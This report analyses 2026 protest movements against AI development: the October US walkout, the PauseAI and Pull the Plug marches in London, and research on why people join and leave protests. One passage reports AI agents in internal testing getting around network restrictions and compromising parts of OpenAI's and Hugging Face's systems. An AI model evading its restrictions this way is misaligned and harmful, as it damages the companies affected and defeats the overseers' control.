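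The walkout's condition about shared benefits goes beyond PauseAI's conditions, which are safety and democratic control. Even a company with a perfectly safe model would have to wait for a plan to share the gains. This gives worried students and nurses a stake in the demand, but opponents also have another point to dispute, since Americans disagree about how to share wealth at least as much as about AI.

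The proposed freeze also did not depend on what other countries did. The Boston organisers called for a "national freeze" (Boston 25 News, *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, 2026). In March, Stop the AI Race had marched for a pause only if every other major laboratory also stopped, but it now supported a demand that American companies stop regardless. It may have seen the walkout as a way to build pressure, and in November it returned to asking for an international agreement.

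### The comparison with 1982

Irreplaceable modelled its appeal on the nuclear freeze movement. Its page says that experts called a nuclear freeze naive, that a million people filled New York's Central Park on 12 June 1982, and that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". It adds that "they walked out in 1982" and that it is now its readers' turn. The 1982 protest was a march on a Saturday, so few people can have walked out of work or school to attend. A million is a common estimate of the crowd, but a photo caption in Solomon's *Time for a Transnational Uprising Against a Reckless Escalation* (2023) gives 750,000.

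A month before the walkout, the journalist Garrison Lovely had made the case for the comparison with the nuclear freeze movement. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, published a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Lovely (2026) explains in *Freeze AI!* that the proposal was simple enough for people without technical training to discuss. That year peace activists put a freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts, and it won 59 percent of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried. Later freeze measures passed almost everywhere they were put to a vote, and those votes covered about a third of the American electorate.

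Lovely thinks AI campaigners can copy the breadth and simplicity of the nuclear freeze movement. Its supporters included mainstream Democrats, radical pacifists, retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, unions and people who wanted a balanced budget. The historian Henry Maar, whom Lovely cites, considers religious groups the movement's most important backers and calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". Irreplaceable wants to recruit faith leaders in 2027, but no church was among its partners in October.

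Forsberg's freeze also applied to both sides, because she thought the public avoided campaigns for unilateral measures. She considered this condition one of the proposal's main strengths. The American campaigners behind the AI walkout borrowed the word "freeze" but dropped the condition, which left them open to the objection about China that Casar had struggled with.

The movements also grew in a different order. Forsberg's supporters spent about two years on education campaigns and local votes before the great march, whereas Irreplaceable called a national action two months after its launch. The closest equivalent to the freeze votes is the local ballot measures on data centres two weeks after the walkout, but those concerned buildings in the voters' own towns.

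Saying that the march made the superpowers step back also exaggerates its effect. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the two governments never agreed to a freeze. That autumn the United States began deploying new missiles in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators left the arms talks. The two governments signed the treaty that eliminated those missiles in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power. The movement probably helped make Reagan more willing to negotiate, but its influence is hard to separate from Gorbachev's.

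*Today’s AI Threat*, a commentary from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, argues that it is misleading to equate the danger from AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack, and that doing so could encourage the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. Irreplaceable was comparing protests more than weapons, but "doomsday machine" is a Cold War phrase, and the organisers presumably wanted people to feel that kind of fear.

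### Who walked out

KQED reported protests in 50 American cities and college campuses on 20 October. Four days earlier, Irreplaceable had listed only 22 sites, 19 of them campuses. Each was marked "details coming soon" and linked to the same sign-up page. None was in California or New York, where protests did take place, so local organisers must have added many sites in the last few days before the walkout.

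There are few published counts:

- In San Francisco, about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office. Jeremy Ornstein of Irreplaceable led the rally, and Max Blair of Stop the AI Race also spoke.
- At the State University of New York's Purchase campus, News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported "dozens" of students from different subjects. Students at Fordham University in New York City also walked out.
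- In Boston, organisers expected students from seven universities, including Harvard and MIT, to gather with professors and workers outside the Massachusetts State House. This may have been one of the larger rallies, but the published figures do not include a turnout for it.

If every site had drawn two dozen people, the national total would have been about 1,200, and with 50 at each it would have been 2,500. These are guesses based on very little evidence, and they could be too low if there were a few big rallies. Either total would be several times the size of the London march in February, though spread across the country, and far smaller than the crowd of 1982.

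Most participants outside San Francisco seem to have been students. Ryan Dolinsky, a final-year student of mathematics, computer science and social sciences at Purchase, feared that AI would take the coding and other entry-level jobs that graduates apply for. Zoe Marks, another final-year student, thought that people could no longer write a basic essay without AI. Quincy Aust, a first-year student at Fordham, called AI dangerous and unregulated. In San Francisco, the signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". The idea of AI killing everyone was much more prominent in the quotations on Irreplaceable's website than in the reasons protesters gave to the press, though reporters choose whom to quote and some protesters surely feared extinction.

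### Many partners, few protesters

About as many people stood outside OpenAI as there were organisations on the partner list. National Nurses United alone has more than 200,000 members. If one in a hundred of them had joined a protest somewhere, they would probably have outnumbered all the other protesters.

The low turnout is weak evidence that the partner organisations' members disagreed with the demand. Many may never have heard about the walkout, and some would have found it hard to join. An organisation can add its name to a protest's website with one email, but bringing members takes weeks of phone calls and meetings, and several partners had joined within the final week. Walking out was also harder for some members than others, since a nurse who walks off a ward leaves patients behind and may break her contract, while a student who leaves a lecture risks very little. The walkout was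 also on a Tuesday, and the September march in San Francisco, another weekday protest, had drawn a similar crowd of about two dozen.

The partners may still have helped in other ways. A local television station is more likely to cover a student walkout that is part of a national day of action, and a member of Congress has more reason to listen to a nurses' union than to a new group with no members. Through the list, extinction-focused groups also came into contact with organisations that know how to run long campaigns.

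It is unclear what Irreplaceable did with those contacts. By 12 November it was no longer actively hiring, perhaps because it had filled the jobs it advertised in August or had stopped growing. The Sanders–Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, so its sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce it. Irreplaceable originally planned to bring its coalition together and agree on demands in 2027 as well.

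## Two separate London marches, November and December 2026

The two main British groups, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, marched together in February but later organised separately, while American groups with different fears were joining forces for the October walkout. That autumn PauseAI held its own protest at Downing Street and its own march on 21 November. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug led a march with Extinction Rebellion. Neither group appears to have explained publicly why they marched separately, so there is no good basis for calling it a split.

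### The emergency protest at Downing Street

PauseAI called the Downing Street protest about a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10 percent. Huck reported that Laiba Rehman, the volunteer who had put her degree on hold, helped organise it. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) gives the date as Tuesday 15 September, while *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) gives it as Wednesday 16 September. Tuesday is more likely, because Foot interviewed Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK at the protest, while IBTimes UK used a stock photograph.

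Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI's campaign in the previous few days. Miller said that the group had grown steadily for three years and that "suddenly last week it has all completely changed".

PauseAI had been counting on something like this. *One year of PauseAI UK*, a strategy paper its leaders wrote after the February march, argued that the group should organise people who were already worried and not put much effort into persuading the rest of the public, because progress in AI would frighten them anyway. After a "warning shot", meaning an AI incident serious enough to alarm the country, the leaders imagined daily protests outside Downing Street until the prime minister opened negotiations for a global pause. September's events were milder, a resignation and news stories about AI agents hacking companies, and PauseAI does not seem to have kept up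 daily protests.

The warning also became more alarming as people repeated it. Hubinger's estimate covered the ten years to 2036. Foot and Miller both spoke of extinction "by the end of the decade", which most readers would take to mean 2030. Miller thought even 10 percent was "somewhat optimistic" if nobody paused, but he expected people to realise the danger and stop in time.

Foot suggested to Miller that the companies' warnings might be a marketing ploy, a suspicion ethics researchers had voiced in 2023. Miller called this "totally understandable" but pointed out that many leading scientists shared the fear.

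Miller also argued that PauseAI's demand was easier to meet than those of climate campaigners, because nobody would have to give up using energy: "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI." This is true for most individuals, who would keep the AI tools they already have, but much less true for the governments that would have to agree a treaty and check that everyone obeyed it.

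On the same Tuesday, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told the Trades Union Congress in Brighton that the government needed to "heed the warnings" and was "ready to work with international partners". She did not promise a pause or anything else that PauseAI could hold the government to.

### PauseAI's march of 21 November

PauseAI's strategy paper had set a target for its next big protest of at least twice the turnout of the February march, or about 600 people. PauseAI planned to hold a conference in London with well-known speakers and ask everyone who registered to come to a protest at around the same time, since people sign up for talks more readily than for marches.

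It is uncertain whether PauseAI reached the target. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the crowd at around 1,000 and reported that PauseAI had called the march its largest rally to date. *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, an Albanian-language report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, put it at "hundreds". Anadolu's reporter interviewed people on the march, whereas Mills mentioned it in passing two weeks later and did not say who had counted. Both figures could be right if the crowd was, say, 800 or 900, but "several hundred" is the safer estimate.

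PauseAI UK has claimed that attendance doubles about every seven months. At that rate, February's crowd of 300 would have grown to a little over 700 by late November. If the true figure was 1,000, the protests were growing faster than the claimed trend, and if it was 400, they were well behind it. But PauseAI UK conceded, in reply to comments on the strategy paper, that 300 could overstate its own growth because Pull the Plug brought part of the February crowd. It thought that counting only half the marchers as its own would be too few, because many had come for both groups. So even a crowd of 400 in November would probably mean that PauseAI was bringing out many more people by itself than it had nine months earlier.

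The September surge may explain much of this, but only a small share of the new supporters marched. If "tens of thousands" meant just 20,000 people and 1,000 marched, fewer than one in twenty of the new supporters came, since some of the marchers must have been earlier supporters. Many of those who signed up may live far from London.

The marchers wanted a formal moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls, according to Mills. In February PauseAI had asked chief executives to promise to stop if their rivals did. By November it was asking for a moratorium, which only governments could enforce.

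All three marchers Anadolu Ajansı interviewed talked about extinction. Chris, 33, thought that AI might go from roughly human level to a powerful superintelligence within a year or two, and that such a system could wipe out humanity while pursuing more power. He admitted that this sounded like science fiction. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people could do it safely. Josh, 24, thought that an AI smarter than all humans could endanger everyone on the planet. Alastair, 60, expected an intelligence explosion that would make humanity lose control over events, and wanted countries to cooperate to end a race that he said nobody would win.

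Three people are not a sample, but the contrast with the mixed complaints that reporters heard in February is striking.

Chris did bring up one present-day problem, the cybersecurity risks of AI, which he called massive and important but separate from the further danger that had brought him to the march. Four months earlier, during internal testing, AI agents had got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Incidents like this could interest both camps, because a hacked company is an actual victim and an AI agent that evades its restrictions is a small example of what extinction-focused campaigners fear. Miller had used the hacking in the same way in September, saying he hoped people would "only have to see the hacking, rather than the biological threats".

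### The March Against the Machines on 5 December

In February both groups used the name "March Against the Machines", which PauseAI put at the top of its registration page. PauseAI's later strategy paper called the same event the "March for AI Safety". Pull the Plug kept the original name for its December march, which it advertised in *Let People Control AI* as "a major national demonstration calling for AI regulation".

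The march began outside the BBC's headquarters in Portland Place at noon and went to Downing Street. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026), a Socialist Worker report, described giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Royle and Mills both put the crowd at "hundreds". A Telugu-language account, *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026), called the protest huge but gave no figure. These accounts are too vague to show whether this march was bigger than PauseAI's. Police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon.

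Mills named both Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug as organisers, while Royle named only Pull the Plug. The partnership is unsurprising, since Frieda Lurken co-founded both groups. After the February march, an Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer had already written that the march's message matched the climate group's three demands: "Tell the Truth", "Act Now" and "Decide Together". The last is a call for citizens' assemblies, which is also Pull the Plug's main demand.

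Campaigners against data centres were much more prominent than in February, when most of them were protesting elsewhere. Thirty-five people came by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks wants to build a data centre and a large battery site near Great Torrington. One of them, Paul, told Royle that the project was "unneeded and totally unregulated" and that there had been no genuine consultation. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about water after a severe drought. She said the site would need billions of litres in an extremely dry year, but XLinks says its closed cooling system will not drain local supplies. A sealed system needs little water once filled, so Cheryl could be right only if the site also used another kind of cooling in hot weather.

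Hajera, from the campaign group Nijjor Manush, told the rally that the housing minister, Angela Rayner, had ignored residents and the local council in pushing through luxury housing, offices and a data centre at the old Truman Brewery in Brick Lane. Hajera mainly objected that the development would drive up housing costs in a borough already in a housing crisis. Thea, a student, spoke about graduating into a stagnant economy with widespread unemployment. Tom, from Pull the Plug, called AI "extractive capitalism at its worst".

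According to Mills, the march also attracted the activist Daze Aghaji and Duncan McCann, head of technology at the Good Law Project, a campaign group that brings legal cases.

When people signed up, Pull The Plug invited them to choose a bloc to march with: climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union, student or "other". It is unclear whether they marched in these blocs on the day, but the list does show whom the organisers were trying to recruit. A trade unionist or a climate campaigner could march with people they already knew, behind their own banner, without first becoming an "AI activist". People worried about extinction had no bloc of their own and would have had to choose "other".

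Pull the Plug scheduled a people's assembly for four o'clock, after the march. In February, participants had discussed their own fears, and one marcher had objected that protesters could not represent the public. This time the organisers planned to discuss the results of what they called the UK's first major citizens' assembly on AI. This is a better use of the gathering because, if the citizens' assembly was a representative sample, its recommendations may reflect what the public would want after hearing the evidence. The protesters could then discuss how to campaign for them.

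### The two calls compared

Pull the Plug set out its case on its sign-up page and website. PauseAI's case is clear from its demand in November, its leaders' statements and its strategy paper.

| | PauseAI, 21 November | Pull the Plug, 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Future AI that humans cannot control, with extinction as the worst outcome | Misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, strained public services and environmental damage |
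| Culprit | A "reckless race" between companies and between countries | "Big Tech", and a government that repeats its promises |
| Remedy | A moratorium until there are verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls | Regulation, democratic oversight and binding citizens' assemblies |
| Intended audience | People worried about future AI, including many who have never campaigned | Existing movements, and anyone concerned about the effects of AI |

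Pull the Plug's call mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence. The closest thing to either on the day may have been a placard that read "Stop AI before it stops us". The organisers emphasised that AI's harms fall unequally, and named women, racialised people, trans people and those dealing with the social and justice systems as the worst affected. PauseAI has no comparable list, because the harm it fears most would affect everyone equally.

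Pull the Plug's sign-up page for the February march did not mention a pause either. The group complained then that people were losing "creativity, security, connection, and a livable future" because of a few technology companies. By December it was also blaming the government, and the route had changed to match, ending at Downing Street instead of passing the companies' offices. PauseAI was also focusing on the government by then. The two groups may have agreed more about whom to pressure in the autumn than in February.

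Pull the Plug's demand for a citizens' assembly and PauseAI's demand for a moratorium overlap on democratic control but could conflict. PauseAI may be confident that informed citizens would choose a pause. But if an assembly heard the evidence and voted to let frontier research continue, Pull the Plug's demand would have been met and PauseAI's would not.

The groups also differ in style. PauseAI's strategy is to stay "strictly non-partisan", speak in a measured tone and appeal to a "silent majority" who are not very politically active. Speeches about extractive capitalism would put off some of those people. A climate or anti-racist group, though, might see little reason to bring its members to a march where nobody mentioned the harms it campaigns against.

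### Whether the February alliance lasted

Reporters did not name any group or speaker who took part in both autumn marches, but they wrote little about PauseAI's march, and neither Anadolu Ajansı nor Mills named its speakers. Pull the Plug invited "any and all organisations and individuals" to its march, an invitation that would have included PauseAI. Some people very likely went to both marches, since they were two weeks apart and both on a weekend.

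Two groups like these have good reasons to march separately even if they are on friendly terms. Each could choose its own speakers, which would have suited both the February marcher who wanted more about extinction and the one who wanted less. The Devon residents could also talk at length about their town without sharing the time with speeches about extinction. If both crowds were at least as big as the joint march and few people attended both, the groups together brought out about twice as many people as in February. But the September warnings and months of news about AI would probably have increased turnout at a joint march too, so this does not show that marching separately worked better.

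The argument that the alliance faded rests mostly on the groups' own earlier statements in its favour. In February PauseAI had promised that the groups would unite "to make all our voices louder". Lurken told Transformer that the two sides needed to come together to have an impact, and Transformer's reporter thought the coalition's next test would be staying together. By that standard, two marches without a shared platform are a disappointment. In the autumn ministers heard separately from people who wanted an international moratorium and people who wanted citizens' assemblies and fewer data centres, and could more easily answer one group and ignore the other.

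PauseAI's strategy paper gives some support to both interpretations. In it, the group's leaders called the February march "a great success of coalition building", which suggests there had been no falling-out by then. But they also wrote that campaigners are often tempted to "water down" their demands, and that focusing on future AI would let PauseAI grow faster than groups focused on present harms. A group that believes this has less reason to share a march once it can draw enough people on its own. The cause could also have been simply a scheduling conflict.

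The evidence fits an alliance that was already loose better than one that broke down. Even in February, the groups had separate sign-up pages with different demands, and they mainly shared a route, a stage and a meal afterwards. By December they no longer shared those, but Pull the Plug had gained allies among people fighting data centres, and PauseAI had found that hundreds of people would march for a moratorium without Pull the Plug's help.

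## Who takes part, how they are recruited and why they stay

Nobody appears to have published a survey of people who protest against AI, so what is known about them comes from reporters' interviews and organisers' impressions. Reporters don't choose whom to interview at random, and they probably favour people with striking signs or unusual stories. Sociologists do survey other marches, such as the October 2025 "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration in Washington, where 59 percent of those surveyed disagreed with political violence, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Protesters Increasingly Reject Political Violence, 'No Kings' Survey Finds* (2025). A similar figure for AI marchers would have been useful after the attack on Sam Altman's home.

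### Who takes part

| Protest | Work and age | Politics and earlier activism |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's own protests | Programmers, researchers and other professionals, many of them young | Officially non-partisan; most early volunteers were new to campaigning |
| London, February 2026 | Illustrators, musicians, teachers, programmers | Mostly left-wing speeches; several organisers came from climate campaigns |
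| San Francisco, March and July 2026 | Technology workers and researchers, with a wider mix invited in July | Many had stayed away from earlier AI protests |
| Stop AI's blockades | Few people, including a teacher in her late sixties and a father of two in his forties | Some had long records of protest on other issues |
| Data centre campaigns | Residents of all ages, including farmers | Supporters of both main American parties |
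| Creative and nursing unions | Actors, writers, animators, nurses | Experienced in collective bargaining |
| Walkout, October 2026 | Mostly students | Progressive partner organisations |

Many members of the extinction-focused groups have technical jobs and little experience of protest. After leaving the AI industry, Maxime Fournes volunteered full-time for PauseAI for two years. Two of the founders of PauseAI's Australian branch are a maths teacher with no political connections and an IT automation worker who felt "unsuited, both temperamentally and skill-wise" to advocacy. Both described their experiences in replies to da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an appeal for funds from June 2026.

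People who join a group focused on extinction may be more worried about other problems with AI. The maths teacher estimated that about half of those who join PauseAI in Australia are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. A reporter who interviews someone holding a PauseAI placard may therefore be talking to either kind of member.

People also need free time to protest. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join social movements, cites the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that took volunteers to Mississippi to register Black voters. Only 22 percent of the volunteers had full-time jobs, and most of those were teachers on their summer break. Fewer than 10 percent were married and 2 percent had children. Volunteering for a summer in Mississippi was far more demanding than protesting for an afternoon in London,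 but free time probably helps explain why students dominated a walkout on a Tuesday. The need for free time is also a problem for campaigners who appeal to parents' fears for their children, since parents are among the people with the least time to march.

About 90 percent of McAdam's volunteers, however, had already been active in a civil rights group or another political, religious or civic organisation. PauseAI has had to teach many of its volunteers how to run a meeting or approach a politician, while Pull the Plug and Irreplaceable could start with people who had done both for years.

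### Wide concern and small crowds

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent of American adults, equivalent to about 140 million people, were more concerned than excited about AI. Even if 2,500 people joined the October walkout, which is a high estimate, only about one in 56,000 of those concerned adults took part.

Most supporters of any cause do not attend its protests. In a 1987 paper, the Dutch social scientists Klandermans and Oegema identified where supporters drop out, using a demonstration against the deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. About 550,000 people attended the demonstration in The Hague in October 1983. The researchers questioned a sample of residents in one Dutch community and divided the process of taking part into four steps. A person had to sympathise with the cause, be reached by news of the event or an appeal to attend, want to go,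 and overcome obstacles such as illness or work.

The table applies their percentages to an imaginary town of 25,000 people.

| Step | Share of all residents | People left | People lost at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathised with the cause | 74% | 18,500 | 6,500 |
| Had also been reached | 59% | 14,750 | 3,750 |
| Also wanted to go | 10% | 2,500 | 12,250 |
| Went | 4% | 1,000 | 1,500 |

By far the biggest loss was of people who agreed with the marchers and knew about the march but didn't want to go. According to *Micromobilization*, sympathisers who went usually knew someone else who was going and thought the march would have some effect. It was enough to think it would push the Dutch government to do more against the arms race, even if it didn't stop the missiles. Similarly, someone could have a good reason to join an AI march without expecting it to lead to a pause.

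If American AI campaigners turned out sympathisers at the Dutch rate, about one in 18 of the Americans who are worried about AI by Pew's measure would march, or more than seven million people. The comparison is unfair to the campaigners, because opposing particular missiles is a much more definite opinion than being more concerned than excited about AI, and because the Dutch movement had spent years organising through the churches. But the gap between that figure and actual turnout is so large that most worried Americans have probably never heard of a protest they could join.

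PauseAI's experience in the autumn fits this explanation. In the Dutch study, about one in 15 of the sympathisers the movement had reached went to the march. If September's surge brought PauseAI 20,000 new supporters, the same rate would give about 1,350 marchers, not far above its turnout in November. But people who sign up are presumably keener than the average sympathiser, so PauseAI might have expected a higher rate than the Dutch one.

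Living close to a danger does not ensure that people who object to it will join a protest. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, residents formed a group to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Only 13 percent of the residents who agreed with those aims took part in its activities. When Edward Walsh and Rex Warland asked the others why they had not, 26 percent had not known that the group existed and another 8 percent said nobody had invited them. Another 18 percent were preoccupied with family and personal matters, which a campaign can do little to change. Only 4 percent denied that the problem was serious.

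Few researchers have followed people through all the steps as Klandermans and Oegema did, because that requires finding both the people who marched and those who meant to but didn't. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (2017) is an exception, covering about 2,100 actual and potential participants in a national climate demonstration. It uses their motives and personal networks to predict who drops out.

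### Friends, strangers and the news

*Patterns of Mobilisation* (Walgrave and Klandermans, 2010) reports that in the Dutch study, the movement had reached everyone who took part. Posters, flyers and advertisements reached more people than friends did, but people with a personal link to someone who was going were much more likely to want to go themselves.

The March 2026 protest in San Francisco also grew mainly through friends, although its organisers handed out flyers. Friends pass on information and make it embarrassing to stay at home, and research cited in *Micromobilization* suggests that the social pressure matters more.

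Recruiting through friends also tends to produce a crowd of similar people. Programmers know other programmers, so a San Francisco march that grows this way will include many of them, whatever the general public thinks. This may explain the make-up of the March crowd better than the protesters' demand does.

A movement can recruit strangers when news coverage has already informed people about the issue. Walgrave and Klandermans describe a survey of people who marched against the Iraq War in eight countries on 15 February 2003. About half of the marchers had no connection to any of the organisations behind the marches, and in Britain and the United States the share was more than 60 percent. Almost everyone had heard about the war from newspapers and television, and many already opposed it, so the organisers did not need to know the marchers or their friends.

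AI campaigners have come closest to this in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic reached people whom flyers would not have. PauseAI used sign-up pages to collect the names of frightened people while they were paying attention. But a resignation stays in the news for only a few days, and the march was two months later.

PauseAI has relied mostly on free publicity. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that it would run its first paid campaigns only if its budget rose to about $3.5 million a year. Richer organisations, such as the Future of Life Institute, already fund creators who make online videos about AI. These videos can teach a large audience about the danger, but judging by the Dutch evidence, many viewers who agree will still not want to march unless a friend is going.

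Campaigners can also recruit the members of an existing group all at once, which sociologists call bloc recruitment. The civil rights movement did this through Black churches in the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955. Ministers explained in their sermons what the boycott required of people, church finance committees collected money for it, and ordinary meetings became planning meetings. Pull the Plug tried something similar when it invited trade unionists and climate campaigners to march in their own blocs. In Pittsburgh, a coalition that formed in 2026 to campaign for an AI treaty includes a student effective altruism group, the Pitt Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. The unions won't necessarily bring their members to a protest, as the October walkout showed, but an organiser with a union's support can ask about 1,000 people at once.

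PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026 trained about 80 people from 15 countries. Within weeks, some of them had founded a Belgian branch, and others had started a group of volunteer lawyers to look into suing governments for neglecting the danger from AI. Campus workshops do something similar on a smaller scale, since students who attend can then recruit their classmates.

PauseAI also recruits people through worries other than extinction. In the first half of 2026, its branches began a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used fear of unemployment to start conversations about catastrophe. The French branch ran a public survey that Le Monde shared with its readers, collected more than 70 personal accounts and held demonstrations in three cities on the same day. Such recruitment could be one reason why so many of the people who join PauseAI care more about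 other issues than about extinction.

### The pledge to march on Washington

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has tried to recruit for a much bigger march with a conditional pledge. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, invites readers to promise to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same promise. No date has to be set until the pledge reaches that number.

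*Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015) describes the problem that the pledge's condition addresses. People don't want to join a protest they expect to be small, because a small protest is unlikely to change anything. If enough people stay home for this reason, the protest is small. The condition assures people who sign the pledge that they won't stand in front of the Capitol with only 40 others. The conditional pause that protesters want AI companies to promise would give the companies the same kind of reassurance.

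Few people have signed the pledge so far. In 2026, a supporter urging others to sign put the count at a little over 1,000, about 1 percent of the target. It may have risen since, particularly after the September warnings, but reaching the target would take an enormous increase. A public count can also discourage people from signing by showing how few others have.

In the 1983 study, only about four in ten of the people who wanted to go to the demonstration went. At that rate, 100,000 pledges would bring about 40,000 people to Washington, and fewer if many of those who pledged lived on the other side of the country.

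Many people who intend to do even something easy never do it. In a later study, Oegema and Klandermans followed Dutch people who intended to sign a petition against the missiles. Within a few months, 18.2 percent had changed their minds, and 14.8 percent of the rest never signed, so only about 70 percent of the original group did. Those who dropped out tended to be less committed and to have less support from the people around them. MIRI may have to wait years to reach its target, which gives its signers time to lose interest.

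Some evidence also contradicts the theory that people want to join a big crowd. *Free-Riding for Future* (2021) studied adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne around the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. Some of these people were given information that changed how many others they expected to attend. On average, each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a person's own chance of going by about two-thirds of a percentage point, presumably because they thought they weren't needed.

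If the German result applied to MIRI's march, some signers might stay at home because the pledge had reached its target. But having promised to march should keep some of them from dropping out. The climate strikes were also already famous for drawing huge crowds, so one more person made little difference. AI protests are far smaller, so Klandermans's account seems the better guide to them.

### Why people stay and why they leave

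PauseAI tries to keep people involved after a march by giving them a local group and something specific to do. In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps each new local leader plan a first event, travels to their city and helps hand out flyers. The group then joins a monthly call with other local groups. The national branch suggests topics for the group's meetings and tries to keep it going if its leader leaves.

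This support exists because groups have often depended on one or two people. Da Rui and Fournes write that a young group could end, and sometimes did, when a main volunteer became busy or moved away. They don't present these departures as burnout, and outsiders can't easily tell how many volunteers leave from exhaustion rather than for a new job.

Tasks can drive people away if nobody helps with them. The IT worker in Australia spent about six hours on a first email to a politician, then met a member of the politician's staff who claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer left "confused and demoralised". The branch now shares sample emails and the replies they received, and sends an experienced volunteer to first meetings. PauseAI has also introduced a tool that lets people send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. This makes taking part easier, but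 it involves much less commitment than sitting through an awkward meeting.

People also stay because they enjoy one another's company. Klandermans notes that activists often call their organisation a second family, especially when the rest of society thinks their cause is strange. An AI campaigner whose colleagues find talk of extinction embarrassing can spend an evening with people who don't. Protesters could rest and make friends at the celebration in Dolores Park after the San Francisco protest in March, and over free hot food after the London march in February.

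Why people keep campaigning when they expect to fail is one of the biggest puzzles in research on protest, according to a review by Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans. One explanation is that taking part makes people feel more united and more powerful, whether or not they get what they asked for. In a study the review describes, both success and failure led people to protest again. Success made them proud and more confident that protest worked, while failure made them angry.

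Researchers most often connect protest with anger, while fear tends to discourage it. People are more likely to get angry and act when they think their side is strong, and more likely to be frightened and withdraw when they think it is weak. This is a problem for campaigners who focus on extinction, because their message is frightening and their opponents are among the richest companies in the world. Some campaigners also offer hope by pointing to small victories and insisting that a treaty is possible. Da Rui and Fournes think one of the main reasons so few people try to stop AI is the belief that nobody can.

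Marches also let people who fear extinction be sad about it in public, among others who feel the same. Many of them otherwise deal with it as an intellectual puzzle or a subject for dark jokes. At the March protest in San Francisco, the statistician Will Fithian was visibly moved when he spoke about his son's future, and at least one other speaker thought it was the best speech of the day. Sadness seems to have led Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder who reportedly gave up on nonviolence, away from the group. The research review associates violent protest with contempt for opponents and a feeling of having nothing left to lose.

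Other people leave because of how campaigners treat each other. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US often tells people on social media that working for an AI company is personally and morally wrong. In the replies to da Rui and Fournes, a fellow campaigner whom she had criticised called her attacks personal and unwarranted, and said they would never donate to PauseAI US while she was involved. One of Elmore's colleagues replied that people who join AI companies otherwise hear little but praise, and another reader liked her posts enough to consider donating. Being blunt may attract some committed supporters, but it has evidently reduced goodwill towards PauseAI US among some people who share its fear of extinction.

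Until late 2025, a group of around 20 people set PauseAI's direction, and different members attended each meeting. A small paid team then replaced the group. Joep Meindertsma, the founder, moved to the board, and senior volunteers now give their views through an advisory council. This probably makes decisions quicker, but volunteers who used to help make them may feel less attached to an organisation that only consults them.

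### PauseAI's branches and budget

By June 2026 PauseAI had more than 15 national groups and thousands of supporters, and about 200 people were applying to volunteer each month. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that newcomers were arriving faster than the organisation as a whole could take them in, although some branches had room.

Each PauseAI branch can run its own campaigns, but it has to accept the same core values, public positions and code of conduct, and PauseAI can withdraw the branch's right to use the name. The French branch is the strongest, with more than 100 paying members and its own paid staff, and it started ten local groups between December 2025 and June 2026. PauseAI had no organised presence in Asia, which is a serious gap for a campaign that wants a treaty with China.

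PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since it began in 2023, or about $200,000 a year. That is roughly $13,000 a year for each of 15 countries. Its leaders said they needed $300,000 a year just to keep the central team and hold two conferences, about $1 million to grow as planned, and $3.5 million to expand in every area. They expected to run out of money in October 2026, but PauseAI still marched in London in November, so it had evidently found more money or enough volunteers to carry on.

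Da Rui and Fournes were asking for donations, so their more optimistic claims deserve some caution. Fournes was more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years. They wrote that people who came to the February assembly in London because of AI's present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". But a marcher who was there reported that people at one table could agree only on letting people hide AI chat buttons.

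PauseAI US raises its own money and is small for its prominence. In mid-2026 it had three employees, including Elmore, and its development director said others had called its budget a "shoestring".

### The charge of manufactured protest

Some critics think wealthy donors have manufactured the protests. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who partly blamed campaigners for the attack on Altman's home, has long argued that a few rich people fund much of the field that warns about extinction from AI. Most of them are connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Da Rui and Fournes complain that parts of the AI industry also portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants.

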